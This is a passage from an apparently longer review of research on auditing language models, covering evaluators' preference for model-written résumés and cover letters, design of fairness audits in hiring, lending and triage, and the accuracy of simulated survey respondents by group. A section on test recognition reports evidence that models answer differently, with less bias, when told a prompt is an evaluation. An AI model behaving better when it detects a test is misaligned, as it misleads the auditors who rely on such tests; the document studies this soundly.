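Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate text it wrote above equivalent text by people or other models. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, measured it with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were widely used. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest. An evaluator then saw only the two summaries, in random order, and had to choose the stronger one.

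Eight of the nine evaluators chose their own summaries more often than the human ones. After an adjustment for length, tone, vocabulary and similar features, five large models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%. Self-preference here is the rate at which a model would choose its own summary minus the rate at which it would choose an otherwise similar human one, so GPT-4o's 82% means rates of about 91% and 9%.

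Better writing might explain some of this, so Xu and colleagues also asked people to judge a sample of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently picked their own summaries even where the human judges preferred the human-written ones. This check was small, with three people each judging 30 pairs per comparison.

The preference also affected simulated shortlists. Five candidates each entered twice, once with their own summary and once with the evaluator's, and competed for four places. The evaluator's versions were 23% to 60% more likely to win a place, depending on the occupation. The advantage would probably be smaller among real applicants, who differ in more than their wording.

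When both summaries came from models, the results were much weaker and less consistent. After the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 15.5 percentage points over Llama's and by 12 over GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant when human judgements were the standard of quality. The effect in this study is therefore mostly a preference for model-written text over human text, with only a small part specific to the evaluator's own text.

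### A taste that models share

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues to separate models' preference for their own text from their preference for model-written text in general. Five models each wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, and the same five then chose between those descriptions and human ones. All the models tended to choose certain models' descriptions more often, and some models chose model-written text more often regardless of which model wrote it. After adjusting for both tendencies, Żatuchin found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

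The experiment could easily have missed a preference smaller than about three points, and none of its models is newer than 2024. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to the company's business. But the counts are public, and a study of newer models suggests the same conclusion.

That study, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), had eleven models write cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job, for a total of 5,500 letters. Nine of the models also served as evaluators and scored each candidate from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together. With repeated runs, this came to 414,000 evaluations.

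The evaluators broadly agreed about which models wrote the best letters. When they saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B's scored 0.53 points below it. When they also saw the CV, the best writer's advantage fell to 0.12 points. In that condition, DeepSeek V4 Flash overrated its own letters the most, by 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did not overrate its own. The evaluators overall overrated DeepSeek V4 Flash's letters by 0.10 points, so only about half of the 0.22 is a preference for its own writing.

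These differences are small but can change who gets an interview. Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 stronger candidates for a job letters from one model and the 25 weaker candidates letters from another. When everyone used the same model, roughly two of the stronger candidates fell out of the top 25. In the worst pairing, the mismatch displaced another 1.8. Measurable features of the letters, such as readability and similarity to the job advertisement, explained the scores almost as well as the writer's identity did. The evaluators therefore seem to respond to how a letter reads and don't need to recognise who wrote it.

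An experiment that removed differences in writing style supports that reading. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had selected from a common pool. Self-preference disappeared, but labelling a set as the evaluator's own raised its score, regardless of which model had selected it.

Self-preference does appear in other tasks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every model placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that many earlier tests confused bias with quality, since a strong model may be right to prefer its own answer to a weak model's. On present evidence, the preference for model-written text is large and widespread, while the additional preference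 for a model's own text is smaller and depends on the model and the task.

### When the preference cancels

In a matched-pair audit, most of this doesn't matter if one model wrote both versions. Let $Q$ be the score an evaluator gives for the qualifications, $P$ the bonus it gives for the writing style, and $T$, as in the gap formula, its response to the signal of sex. The woman's score minus the man's is then

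$$(Q + P + T) - (Q + P) = T$$

The bonus cancels however large it is. It stays in the result if only one version is model-written, because the gap is then $T + P$. This can happen when an auditor has a model add a disability to a real résumé. Telling the model to make only small edits may not help. When Xu and colleagues had models polish the human summaries instead of replacing them, most evaluators still preferred the polished versions. The auditor should have the model rewrite both versions or neither.

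The bonus also fails to cancel when the generator writes about the two groups in different styles, as GPT-4o mini did when it chose different German synonyms for men and women (see the previous section). Pagan and colleagues found that style also varied with suitability. Almost every writer used simpler language for well-suited candidates than for less suitable ones, and evaluators tended to score readable letters higher. If a generator wrote more readable letters for men, an evaluator that ignored sex would still score the men higher. Adding the name after the text is finished avoids the problem.

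A ceiling on the scores can hide a real bias. Suppose an evaluator would give the human-written versions of a résumé 94 for the man and 90 for the woman. If it adds 10 points for model-written text and the scale stops at 100, the model-written versions both score 100 and the four-point gap disappears.

Yes-or-no decisions have a similar problem. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) provides test profiles for decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. In the hiring test, Claude Haiku 4.5 advanced 99.3% of the clearly suitable candidates, 50.7% of the borderline ones and 0.2% of the clearly unsuitable ones. A small bias could change decisions only about the borderline candidates, so an audit that uses only excellent applicants will almost always find equal treatment.

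### Writers and evaluators from different families

Yashwant and colleagues advise taking the generator and the evaluator from different model families, and some evidence supports this. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) compared models that handle both images and text, and found that when one Qwen model judged another's output, it favoured that output in nine of twelve cases. Żatuchin cites other studies in which judges favoured related models by 3 to 12 points.

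I would still treat using a different model family to write the test material as a minor precaution, because models from different families share preferences. In the cover-letter study, DeepSeek V3.2 had the strongest preferences between writers when evaluators could also see the CV. It most overrated letters from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, ranking both models about two places above the middle of the eleven writers. An auditor who followed the advice and used GPT-5 to test DeepSeek V3.2 would have chosen the writer that DeepSeek V3.2 favoured most.

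Repeating the audit with two or three generators is more informative. One of them should come from the evaluator's own model family, since real applicants use those models too. If the gap between men and women stays about the same whichever model writes the résumés, the writing style is unlikely to be causing it, but if the gap changes sign, at least part of it comes from the text.

### Hiring, lending and triage without a detectable gap

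The format of the question may also produce false results. A benchmark on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, and the open-weight models Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3.

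The researchers took 12 profiles for each domain from AgentFairBench and combined each profile with 40 names, five for each sex in each of four racial groups. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, and ranked applications in sets of four. In some sets, the applications differed only in the race signalled by the name. In others, the applications varied in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. This design disguises the purpose of the test without giving any group better applications.

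The planned analysis had 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female names in three domains and three formats. About two would look significant by chance, so Vohra and Ravikiran applied a correction that raised the standard of evidence for each. None was significant after the correction. The reversal between rating and ranking did not appear either.

These are the hiring results for Black names compared with White names, where a positive number favours Black names:

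| Format | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes-or-no decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking among four | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |

The rating result is less clearly null than the summary suggests. Ratings tended to favour Black names, as in the charity benchmark, but by about half as much. In lending, the difference was +0.045 points (interval +0.016 to +0.074), which would be strong evidence if it were the only comparison, but it was not significant after correction for 36 comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the data also fit a small, consistent advantage in ratings. But when they let two of the models reason before answering, the advantage in hiring shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009.

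### How much the missing gap rules out

An audit can miss a gap because there isn't one or because the test is too weak to find it. Vohra and Ravikiran checked the strength of theirs with planted disparities, known gaps that an auditor puts into the test materials. They planted four in the triage rankings:

| Planted gap | Gap the audit found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
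| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The audit reliably detected planted disparities of 0.25 and above, which shows that the method works. But the ranking gap in the charity benchmark was only 0.067 positions, and this result doesn't show that the method can detect a gap that small.

Stronger evidence comes from equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out gaps larger than a limit set in advance. Vohra and Ravikiran used the charity benchmark's gaps as limits, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. In hiring, they ruled out a rating gap above 0.084 points and a ranking gap above 0.052 positions. They disclose that they collected 12,000 more observations for the ranking figure after seeing the first result. In lending and triage, the rankings could reliably reveal only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232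 positions, respectively, so a ranking penalty as large as the charity benchmark's may exist there.

List position had a detectable effect on the rankings. The candidate listed first of four gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference was 0.049 standard deviations, and the gap between the two figures is within the margin of error. The abstract's conclusion that verdicts reflect the audit's construction "more than demographic bias" is therefore too strong, although the two effects seem to be similar in size.

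The study also used only twelve profiles per domain, a small sample of the applications a screening tool sees, and names are the only signal of race or sex. A model that ignores names might still react to a dialect, a women's college or a photograph. The prompts were very short and left out the company information and instructions that a commercial product would include.

### What test recognition means for the results

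Test recognition occurs when a model identifies a request as a fairness test rather than a real case. It matters because a model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had answered earlier and asked what each had been for. Answering in their own words, the models described 89% of the sets whose applications differed only by race as fairness or bias tests. They had also tied all the candidates in every such set.

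The models also tied every set in which identical applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called 89% of those sets fairness tests too. A tie is the correct answer when the applications are the same, so the ties don't show that the models spotted the test and hid their preferences. Sets of identical applications are therefore not evidence for or against a racial preference, and all the ranking results above come from the disguised sets.

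Recognition rates depend heavily on how researchers ask. In a multiple-choice question that listed "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as an option, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised sets and 74% of sets with no demographic contrast. When they answered in their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised sets that way, and none of the single applications. A high recognition rate may therefore come from the list of options.

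There is evidence that models can answer differently when told they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' values influence their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of a model evaluation. Measured bias fell greatly in almost all the models. This bias did not concern protected attributes, so the effect may be a different size in hiring. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why test-like prompts change results: common bias tests appeared in models' training data, and those tests differ from other text. If so, a model can respond differently to a test without being aware that it is being tested.

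Whichever explanation is right, a fair result on an obvious test is weak evidence that the model is fair in ordinary use, though a biased result is harder to dismiss. Single applications and disguised sets give better evidence, because models rarely describe them as tests unless someone suggests that they are.

### Forced choices and ties

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gives the clearest example of a test format that creates an apparent bias. Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. The versions differed only in a closing section of additional information. In some, this section gave no clue to the applicant's background. In the others, it listed activities and interests that suggested the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. These clues came in three strengths, and every résumé listed English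 as the only language.

Nine open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters guessed the intended background correctly 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with faint clues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, depending on the model. Removing names and languages from a résumé therefore doesn't hide a person's background from a language model.

A model may recognise a candidate's background without acting on it. Chen and Xiao had the nine models compare pairs of résumés in both orders, for 41,717 comparisons in total. When the instructions ruled out ties, the selection-rate ratio against an Anglo comparator was 0.39, less than half the 0.8 minimum under the US four-fifths rule. When the instructions allowed ties, seven of the models called a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the disparity disappeared.

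Part of this is arithmetic. If an evaluator must pick one of two candidates, their selection rates add up to 100%, so raising one rate lowers the other by the same amount. A split of 44% to 56% gives a ratio of 0.79, which is below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. A ratio of 0.39 corresponds to a split of 28% to 72%. If the evaluator barely distinguishes between the candidates, the way it breaks ties determines the ratio.

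The models overwhelmingly picked the résumé that came first. The results also depended on which résumé each one was compared with. In forced choices against a résumé without the closing section, selection rates for the five backgrounds ranged only from 58.8% to 63.4%, so the lowest rate was about 0.93 times the highest.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 figure spurious. It is a poor estimate of what happens in screening, where most of the models shortlisted everyone and suitability scores differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. But allowing ties can hide a weak preference. An employer with one interview place and two equal candidates has to choose, and a tool that usually chose the Anglo candidate would do harm. To test for such a preference, an auditor would need to make the model choose between closing sections that are equally long and equally impressive, presenting each pair in both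 orders.

### A null result and a reversal

Vohra and Ravikiran's result seems to contradict the larger audit by Gao and colleagues, who concluded that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between generations of models. Only GPT-3.5-turbo represents the older generation, so the finding about newer models deserves more weight than the reversal. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names and four showed no significant gap. Seven of the nine gaps remained significant after a correction for testing 14 models. In the same audit, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

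The disagreement is smaller than it appears from the headlines, because the ratings in Vohra and Ravikiran also leaned slightly towards Black names. Qwen3.5-397B, which appears in both studies, gave Black-sounding names 1.04 percentage points more callbacks in one and a rating 0.03 standard deviations higher in the other, though the rating difference could be chance. Morla and colleagues found a lean in the same direction with related profiles. In the four hiring tests where they detected a difference between groups, White men's names scored lowest, 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group.

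The two studies still conflict on yes-or-no decisions. In Gao and colleagues' study, the typical newer model favoured Black-sounding names by about 0.6 percentage points, which is outside the other study's interval of −0.5 to +0.2. I think the most likely explanation is the number of profiles. Gao and colleagues used 6,006 job postings with four pairs of profiles for each, and Qwen3.5-397B changed its decision when the name changed in 5.6% of pairs. If names matter in so few cases, the other study's 12 profiles may include only one or two borderline applicants, or none. Testing those 12 with 40 names gives a precise result for those applications but can't show what happens to others.

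Differences in callback rates between models also make the gaps hard to compare. The models in Gao and colleagues' study advanced anywhere from 13% to 91% of applicants. If a name shifted the log-odds of a callback by 0.1 in every model, the callback rate would move by 2.5 percentage points in a model where it is near 50%, but by only about 0.8 points in one where it is 91%. Part of the apparent difference between models could therefore come from their overall callback rates.

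The models may also have changed. Gao and colleagues suggest that better training is bringing models towards neutrality, but their figures offer little support for this. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex, but GLM-5.1, released a month later, favoured Black-sounding names by 1.60 points, the second-largest gap of that kind in the study.

A model can favour women for interviews and men for pay, which an audit of either decision alone would miss. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 percentage points in callbacks. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, the same model, acting as a recruiter, estimated the man's salary $899 higher than the woman's for the same work history. All five models in that study estimated higher average salaries for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Much of the gap came from the flattering phrases that differed between the versions. When the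 researchers changed only the name, title and pronouns, the man's estimate was still higher in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

Small gaps in short tests may also grow in realistic use. *Before a Human Reads the Name* cites a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, in which adding realistic context to hiring prompts produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Together, these audits suggest that many recent models slightly favour Black and female applicants when deciding whom to interview. They don't support a general claim that language models are fair in hiring or biased in one direction.

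### Checks to run with the audit

The following checks help an auditor tell a biased model from a faulty test. Running them in this order saves the most work, because a failure in an early check makes the later results hard to interpret.

1. **Run placebo pairs.** A placebo pair has two names from the same group, so any gap in the results is noise. It is especially useful for decisions that cancel out on average. GPT-oss-120b had almost no racial gap in Gao and colleagues, yet its decision changed with the name in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs. Nghiem and colleagues warn about this kind of instability, which an average conceals. If two White-sounding names change the decision just as often, race isn't the reason.

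The placebo needs as many groups as the real test. The gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores averages 2.53 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 for two scores, so six groups will seem to differ 2.25 times as much as two repeated runs even when there is no bias. Morla and colleagues found they had made this mistake in an earlier draft, where they interpreted a ratio of 2.4 as substantial disparity.

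2. **Plant a disparity.** In a copy of the test set, the auditor makes one group's applications worse by a known amount, close to the smallest gap that would matter. If the audit doesn't find it, a null result says nothing about gaps of that size. The remedy is usually more profiles. In simulations by Morla and colleagues, a test with 24 profiles and two runs of each detected a gap of half a standard deviation of the model's run-to-run noise 66% of the time. With 36 profiles and three runs, the figure was 97%.

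3. **Show candidates in both orders.** In the product, paper and film comparisons that Żatuchin re-analysed, position alone decided about 40% of the items in a typical run. Reversing the order stops this from favouring either group, but it also shrinks real preferences. If an evaluator prefers one group 70% of the time and position decides 40% of the pairs, the balanced result is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%. The auditor should therefore also report how many choices changed with the order.

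4. **Allow ties and count them.** A high share of ties between identical applications is what a fair evaluator should produce. If the real tool has to put everyone in order, the auditor should run a forced version as well and report it separately.

5. **Use several formats.** These should include the one the real tool uses, since a model that passes on ratings may fail on rankings or salaries. Each format also needs the same applications for every group. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions in a smaller test, Black names suddenly scored 0.32 points lower. The cause turned out to be the way they had drawn the smaller sample, which paired Black names with weaker applications. After they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording was 0.01 points.

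## Surveying simulated respondents and checking them by group

A language model can fill in a questionnaire for about a cent, but its answers alone don't show whether real people would have given them. Researchers check this by comparing simulated answers with human ones, and some comparisons are much easier to pass than others. A simulated sample can match the national percentage while being wrong about every group. It can also match each group's average even if the simulated members of that group all answer almost identically.

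### From personas to percentages

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) simulated the Singapore part of the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs about religion, morality and politics. They wrote one persona for each of the 2,012 participants, using 14 facts such as age, sex, home language, education, job, religion and ethnicity. Each persona copies a real participant, so the combinations of attributes are realistic.

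The prompt introduced the survey in words adapted from the interviewers' script, gave the year as 2020, described the persona and included an example of the answer format. Eight of the questions were about the effects of immigration. Another 19 asked how justifiable acts such as fare evasion or divorce are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 30 times for each persona, producing 60,360 simulated respondents.

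A researcher can ask the questions in separate sessions, so that the model has no record of its earlier answers, or all in one long prompt. When Lam and colleagues tried both, separate sessions took 335 hours and cost $604, while long prompts took 50 hours and cost $302. Of the 75 preprints they reviewed, 66 used separate sessions and 17 used long prompts, with eight using both.

Software then converts the replies into answer codes. The model sometimes refuses to answer or replies in a form the software can't read, and researchers usually treat these replies as missing data. If the refusals come mostly from certain personas, dropping those replies changes the make-up of the sample.

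The last step is weighting. Suppose 30% of the personas have a degree but 40% of the adult population does. Each graduate's answer then counts 40/30 = 1.33 times, and each non-graduate's counts 60/70 = 0.86 times. If 70% of the simulated graduates and 50% of the others favour a policy, weighting moves the result from 56% to 58%. This corrects the share of graduates in the sample but not errors in their answers. If 60% of real graduates favour the policy, weighting gives the simulated graduates' error more influence on the result.

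A poll of 60,360 randomly chosen people would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. That margin doesn't apply to a simulated sample of the same size, because all its answers come from one model and share its errors.

### The case for simulated respondents

In the best-known success, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues gave a language model far more than a short persona. They interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each and gave the model each transcript. The model then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, as that person. Its answers matched the person's own 69% of the time. When the same people took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model's normalised accuracy was 85% (69 divided by 81). The interviews added a good deal,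 since simulations based only on demographic facts reached a normalised accuracy of about 71%.

Commercial tests have also gone well when the task was to rank products. Suchecki and Florès describe a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. The model writes its reaction to a product in ordinary sentences, and software converts the text into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. Across 57 surveys of personal-care products with 9,300 human responses, the method reproduced people's ranking of the products at about 90% of the reliability of repeated human ratings. An accurate ranking is enough for a company choosing which of ten toothpastes to develop, even if the percentages are wrong.

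Suchecki and Florès are critical of the method, but their results give another reason to use it. They estimated the average answer of real Europeans with each persona's profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated with that average at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the answers of the real individuals. A single simulated answer is therefore a better guide than a single interview to what people of a certain kind tend to think. This advantage doesn't last as the sample grows, because the differences between people average out over a hundred interviews, while a hundred simulated answers repeat the same mistake.

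These strengths suit pilot work, in which researchers test a questionnaire before paying for a human survey. Suchecki and Florès recommend simulated respondents for testing questionnaires, exploring which way opinion might lean and comparing broad segments of a population. A pilot can reveal a missing answer option or a question that everybody answers the same way. Mistakes in a pilot also do little harm, since the human survey that follows will expose most of them.

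An exception is the common practice of using the spread of answers in a pilot to decide how many people to recruit, because simulated answers usually have too little spread. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points when the standard deviation (the typical distance of an answer from the average) is 1.2, a survey needs about 141 people per group. If a simulated pilot showed only 24% of that standard deviation, the same calculation would give nine. A real survey with nine people per group would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the difference.

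### Checking the topline

The easiest result to check is the topline, the figure for the whole population. Much of the evidence on it comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so benefits commercially when simulated respondents perform poorly. Its findings are still useful because it publishes comparisons with its own human data.

Verasight's first test, reported in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), compared simulated answers with those of 1,500 adults. The error in Donald Trump's overall approval rating was about 4 percentage points, according to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, but the models did badly on questions that pollsters ask less often. In the second test, neither the newer GPT-5 nor more detailed personas reliably improved accuracy.

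Presidential approval is a favourable case for simulation because pollsters publish the figure every week, so it appears often in training text, and because a respondent's party nearly determines the answer. A question about a new local tax has neither advantage.

In a fourth study, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight tried to build the best simulation it could. The average topline error was 6.6 points. Verasight concluded that simulated samples can recover the broad partisan pattern on a few prominent political questions but fail on almost everything else.

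The 2026 midterm elections offered a test whose answers could not have been in the training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. The synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, and polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4, using a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. With only 14 races, that gap could easily be luck. An 8.3-point error in the margin is also only about 4 points in each candidate's share. The result is evidence against the claim that simulations outperform polls, but it doesn't show that simulations are useless for forecasting elections.

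The Singapore simulation covered opinions that don't follow party lines. The first two rows below use a scale from 0 to 2, where a higher number means a more favourable view of immigration. The other rows use the scale from 1 to 10.

| Average answer | Real people | Separate sessions | One long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants fill important jobs | 1.24 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Immigration gives refugees asylum | 0.52 | 1.76 | 1.30 |
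| Benefits fraud is justifiable | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable | 3.38 | 5.05 | 4.20 |
| Divorce is justifiable | 4.14 | 6.02 | 6.24 |
| Euthanasia is justifiable | 4.06 | 4.34 | 4.10 |

The simulated Singaporeans were stricter than real ones about fraud and violence but more accepting of divorce and homosexuality. They also answered as though everyone agreed that immigrants fill important jobs. Across all 27 questions, the average error was 0.40 standard deviations with separate sessions and 0.37 with one long prompt.

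Lam and colleagues call these estimates moderately faithful, which is generous given that an error of 0.40 standard deviations is 20 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides a population evenly. The test was also easier than a real application would be, because the survey took place years before GPT-5.4's release and the published results may have been in the model's training data.

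### Checking group averages

Errors in opposite directions cancel in the topline, the result for the whole sample. If a simulation overstates support by 12 points among Republicans and understates it by 12 among an equal number of Democrats, the national figure is still correct. In Verasight's fourth study, the errors within party groups ranged from 10.4 to 13.8 points, compared with 6.6 points for the topline.

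The Pew Research Center tested simulated respondents in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), published on 30 September 2026. The study used digital twins, each built from data about one real person, and compared their answers with the results of high-quality polls of people. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to give some answers almost unanimously. Results also varied with the choice of model.

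The larger errors for Republicans fit the leftward drift that Li and colleagues found when models wrote descriptions of American voters and then played them. Noise in the human data can't explain these errors, because Republicans are a large part of any national sample. The errors for Black adults are harder to explain. Noise could contribute, because a national survey includes far fewer Black adults than Republicans. The models may also turn a majority view among Black Americans into a unanimous one. Smith and colleagues' main results don't separate these explanations.

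Pew also has an interest in this question because it depends on human respondents. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, states that real people answer its surveys and that the organisation doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. But academic researchers without that interest have reached similar conclusions.

The most damaging of these academic results is in *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026), which tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values, and the groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for the groups were less accurate than a rule that ignores group differences and gives every group the survey's average answer.

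A little algebra shows how poor a model has to be to lose to that rule. Let $G$ be the typical distance between a group's real average and the average for the whole survey. Suppose the model multiplies these distances by a factor $b$ and also makes other errors of typical size $E$, which are unrelated to the real distances. The model beats the rule only if

$$(b-1)^2G^2 + E^2 < G^2$$

The left side is the model's average squared error and the right side is the rule's. If the model makes no other errors, it is more accurate than the rule whenever $b$ lies between 0 and 2, so even a model that exaggerates every difference by 90% does better than the rule, which ignores the differences. If the model gets the size of the differences right ($b = 1$), its other errors must be smaller than the differences. For example, when groups typically lie 4 points from the average and the model exaggerates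 by half ($b = 1.5$), the other errors must stay below about 3.5 points. Many social groups differ by only a few points on most questions, so topline errors of the size that Verasight found would be enough to make a model less accurate than the rule.

The rule has an advantage because it uses the real survey's average, so someone without a survey can't apply it. A model could also do worse than the rule only because its topline is wrong, even if it reproduces the differences between groups exactly. Subtracting each source's own average before comparing the groups would remove that problem. Ratto's other results suggest that a wrong topline isn't the whole explanation, because the models rarely reproduced which groups differ most, and a constant error in the topline wouldn't change that ranking.

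Accuracy was lowest for disadvantaged groups: people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities. A similar pattern appears in Singapore. Lam and colleagues report that an earlier study by Tan and others found simulations more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. A researcher who simulates a group because it is hard to recruit is therefore likely to be using simulation where it is least accurate.

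### Checking the spread of answers

Even a simulation with correct group averages can make the members of each group too similar. To check this, a researcher calculates the standard deviation of each question's answers within a group and divides the figure for simulated respondents by the figure for human respondents.

Some of the Singapore averages are extreme enough to show the problem on their own. On questions about theft, bribery, terrorism, political violence, benefits fraud, wife-beating and violence against other people, the simulated respondents averaged 1.00 on a scale that starts at 1, whichever way the researchers asked. Practically every simulated respondent therefore gave the lowest answer. Lam and colleagues had to leave six of the 19 moral questions and one of the eight immigration questions out of part of their analysis because the answers did not vary. Most real people also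 condemn these acts, but not all choose the lowest answer. For benefits fraud, the standard deviation among real Singaporeans was about 2.2 points.

Too little spread makes differences between groups look more important than they are. Suppose two groups of real people average 3.2 and 2.8 on some question, with a standard deviation of 1.2 inside each group. Researchers often report such a gap as a multiple of the standard deviation:

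$$d = \frac{3.2-2.8}{1.2} = 0.33$$

Now suppose a simulation gets both averages exactly right but keeps only 24% of the spread. The standard deviation falls to 0.24 × 1.2 = 0.288, and

$$d = \frac{3.2-2.8}{0.288} = 1.39$$

By the usual conventions, the first gap ($d$ = 0.33) is small and the second ($d$ = 1.39) is very large. If the answers follow a bell curve, 63% of the higher group lie above the lower group's average in the first case and 92% in the second. A reader of the simulated study would conclude that the groups hold very different opinions, though the averages are the same as in the human data.

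The error also affects statistical tests, which compare a gap with the spread around it. With 100 respondents per group, the real gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, just enough to be statistically significant. The simulated gap is 9.8 times its standard error. A simulated survey can therefore make small differences look certain when a human survey of the same size would usually miss them.

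Researchers should calculate the spread of answers within each group as well as across the whole sample, because exaggerated differences between groups can hide a lack of variety within them.

### Why some studies find exaggerated gaps and others compressed ones

Pew found that digital twins exaggerate differences between groups. Verasight found that its simulated groups were pulled towards 50–50, which usually brings them closer together. Ratto found both patterns, depending on the topic. Several differences between the studies together explain much of the disagreement.

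One is the unit of measurement. The example below uses the two groups from the previous section, assumed to be equally large, and adds a simulation that halves the gap between them.

| | Gap in points | Spread within groups | Gap in standard deviations | Variance explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 2.7% |
| Simulation with the right gap | 0.4 | 0.288 | 1.39 | 33% |
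| Simulation with half the gap | 0.2 | 0.288 | 0.69 | 11% |

The last simulation halves the gap when it is measured in points but doubles it when it is measured in standard deviations, and group membership explains four times as much of the variance as it should. Researchers using different measures can therefore correctly report opposite results from the same answers. Two results described earlier differ in this way. *Necessary for What?* measured differences in answers and found them much too small, while *When Synthetic Users Fail* measured the share of variation that political views explain and found it much too large. The choice of unit probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the two papers also examined different groups and questions.

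Another cause is the subject of the question. Ratto found that models erased group differences in reports of access to services and other aspects of lived experience, while exaggerating some differences by education, sex and race. A plausible reason is that people write a lot about how groups disagree over politics and values but much less about which groups have trouble seeing a doctor, so models have little text from which to learn differences of the second kind. Ratto's study doesn't test this explanation.

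How much a model exaggerates also depends on the attribute. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that GPT-4o-mini's answers shifted far too much in response to a named party and about the right amount in response to a named race. A study that compares Republicans with Democrats will therefore tend to find exaggeration more often than one that compares ethnic groups. Suchecki and Florès found that a persona's stated values account for more than half of what is predictable in Gemini's answers and about seven tenths in GPT-5-mini's, but only about a third among people. In their data, the models would exaggerate differences between people with different values and could still underestimate differences between countries.

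Noise in the human data makes gaps between groups look larger than they are. With 30 people in each of two groups, the percentages answering yes will differ by about 10 points on average even if the groups hold identical views. A simulation with thousands of respondents per group has almost no such noise. If it correctly shows no gap, a researcher who compares the raw results will wrongly conclude that the model compressed a real difference. Researchers can avoid this error by estimating how much of the human gap is due to chance and subtracting it before judging the model.

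A general claim that simulations exaggerate or compress differences between groups is of little use. Readers can tell which kind of error they are dealing with if a study reports, for each topic, the gap between groups in points, the spread within each group and the margin of error of the human figures.

### Checking whole people

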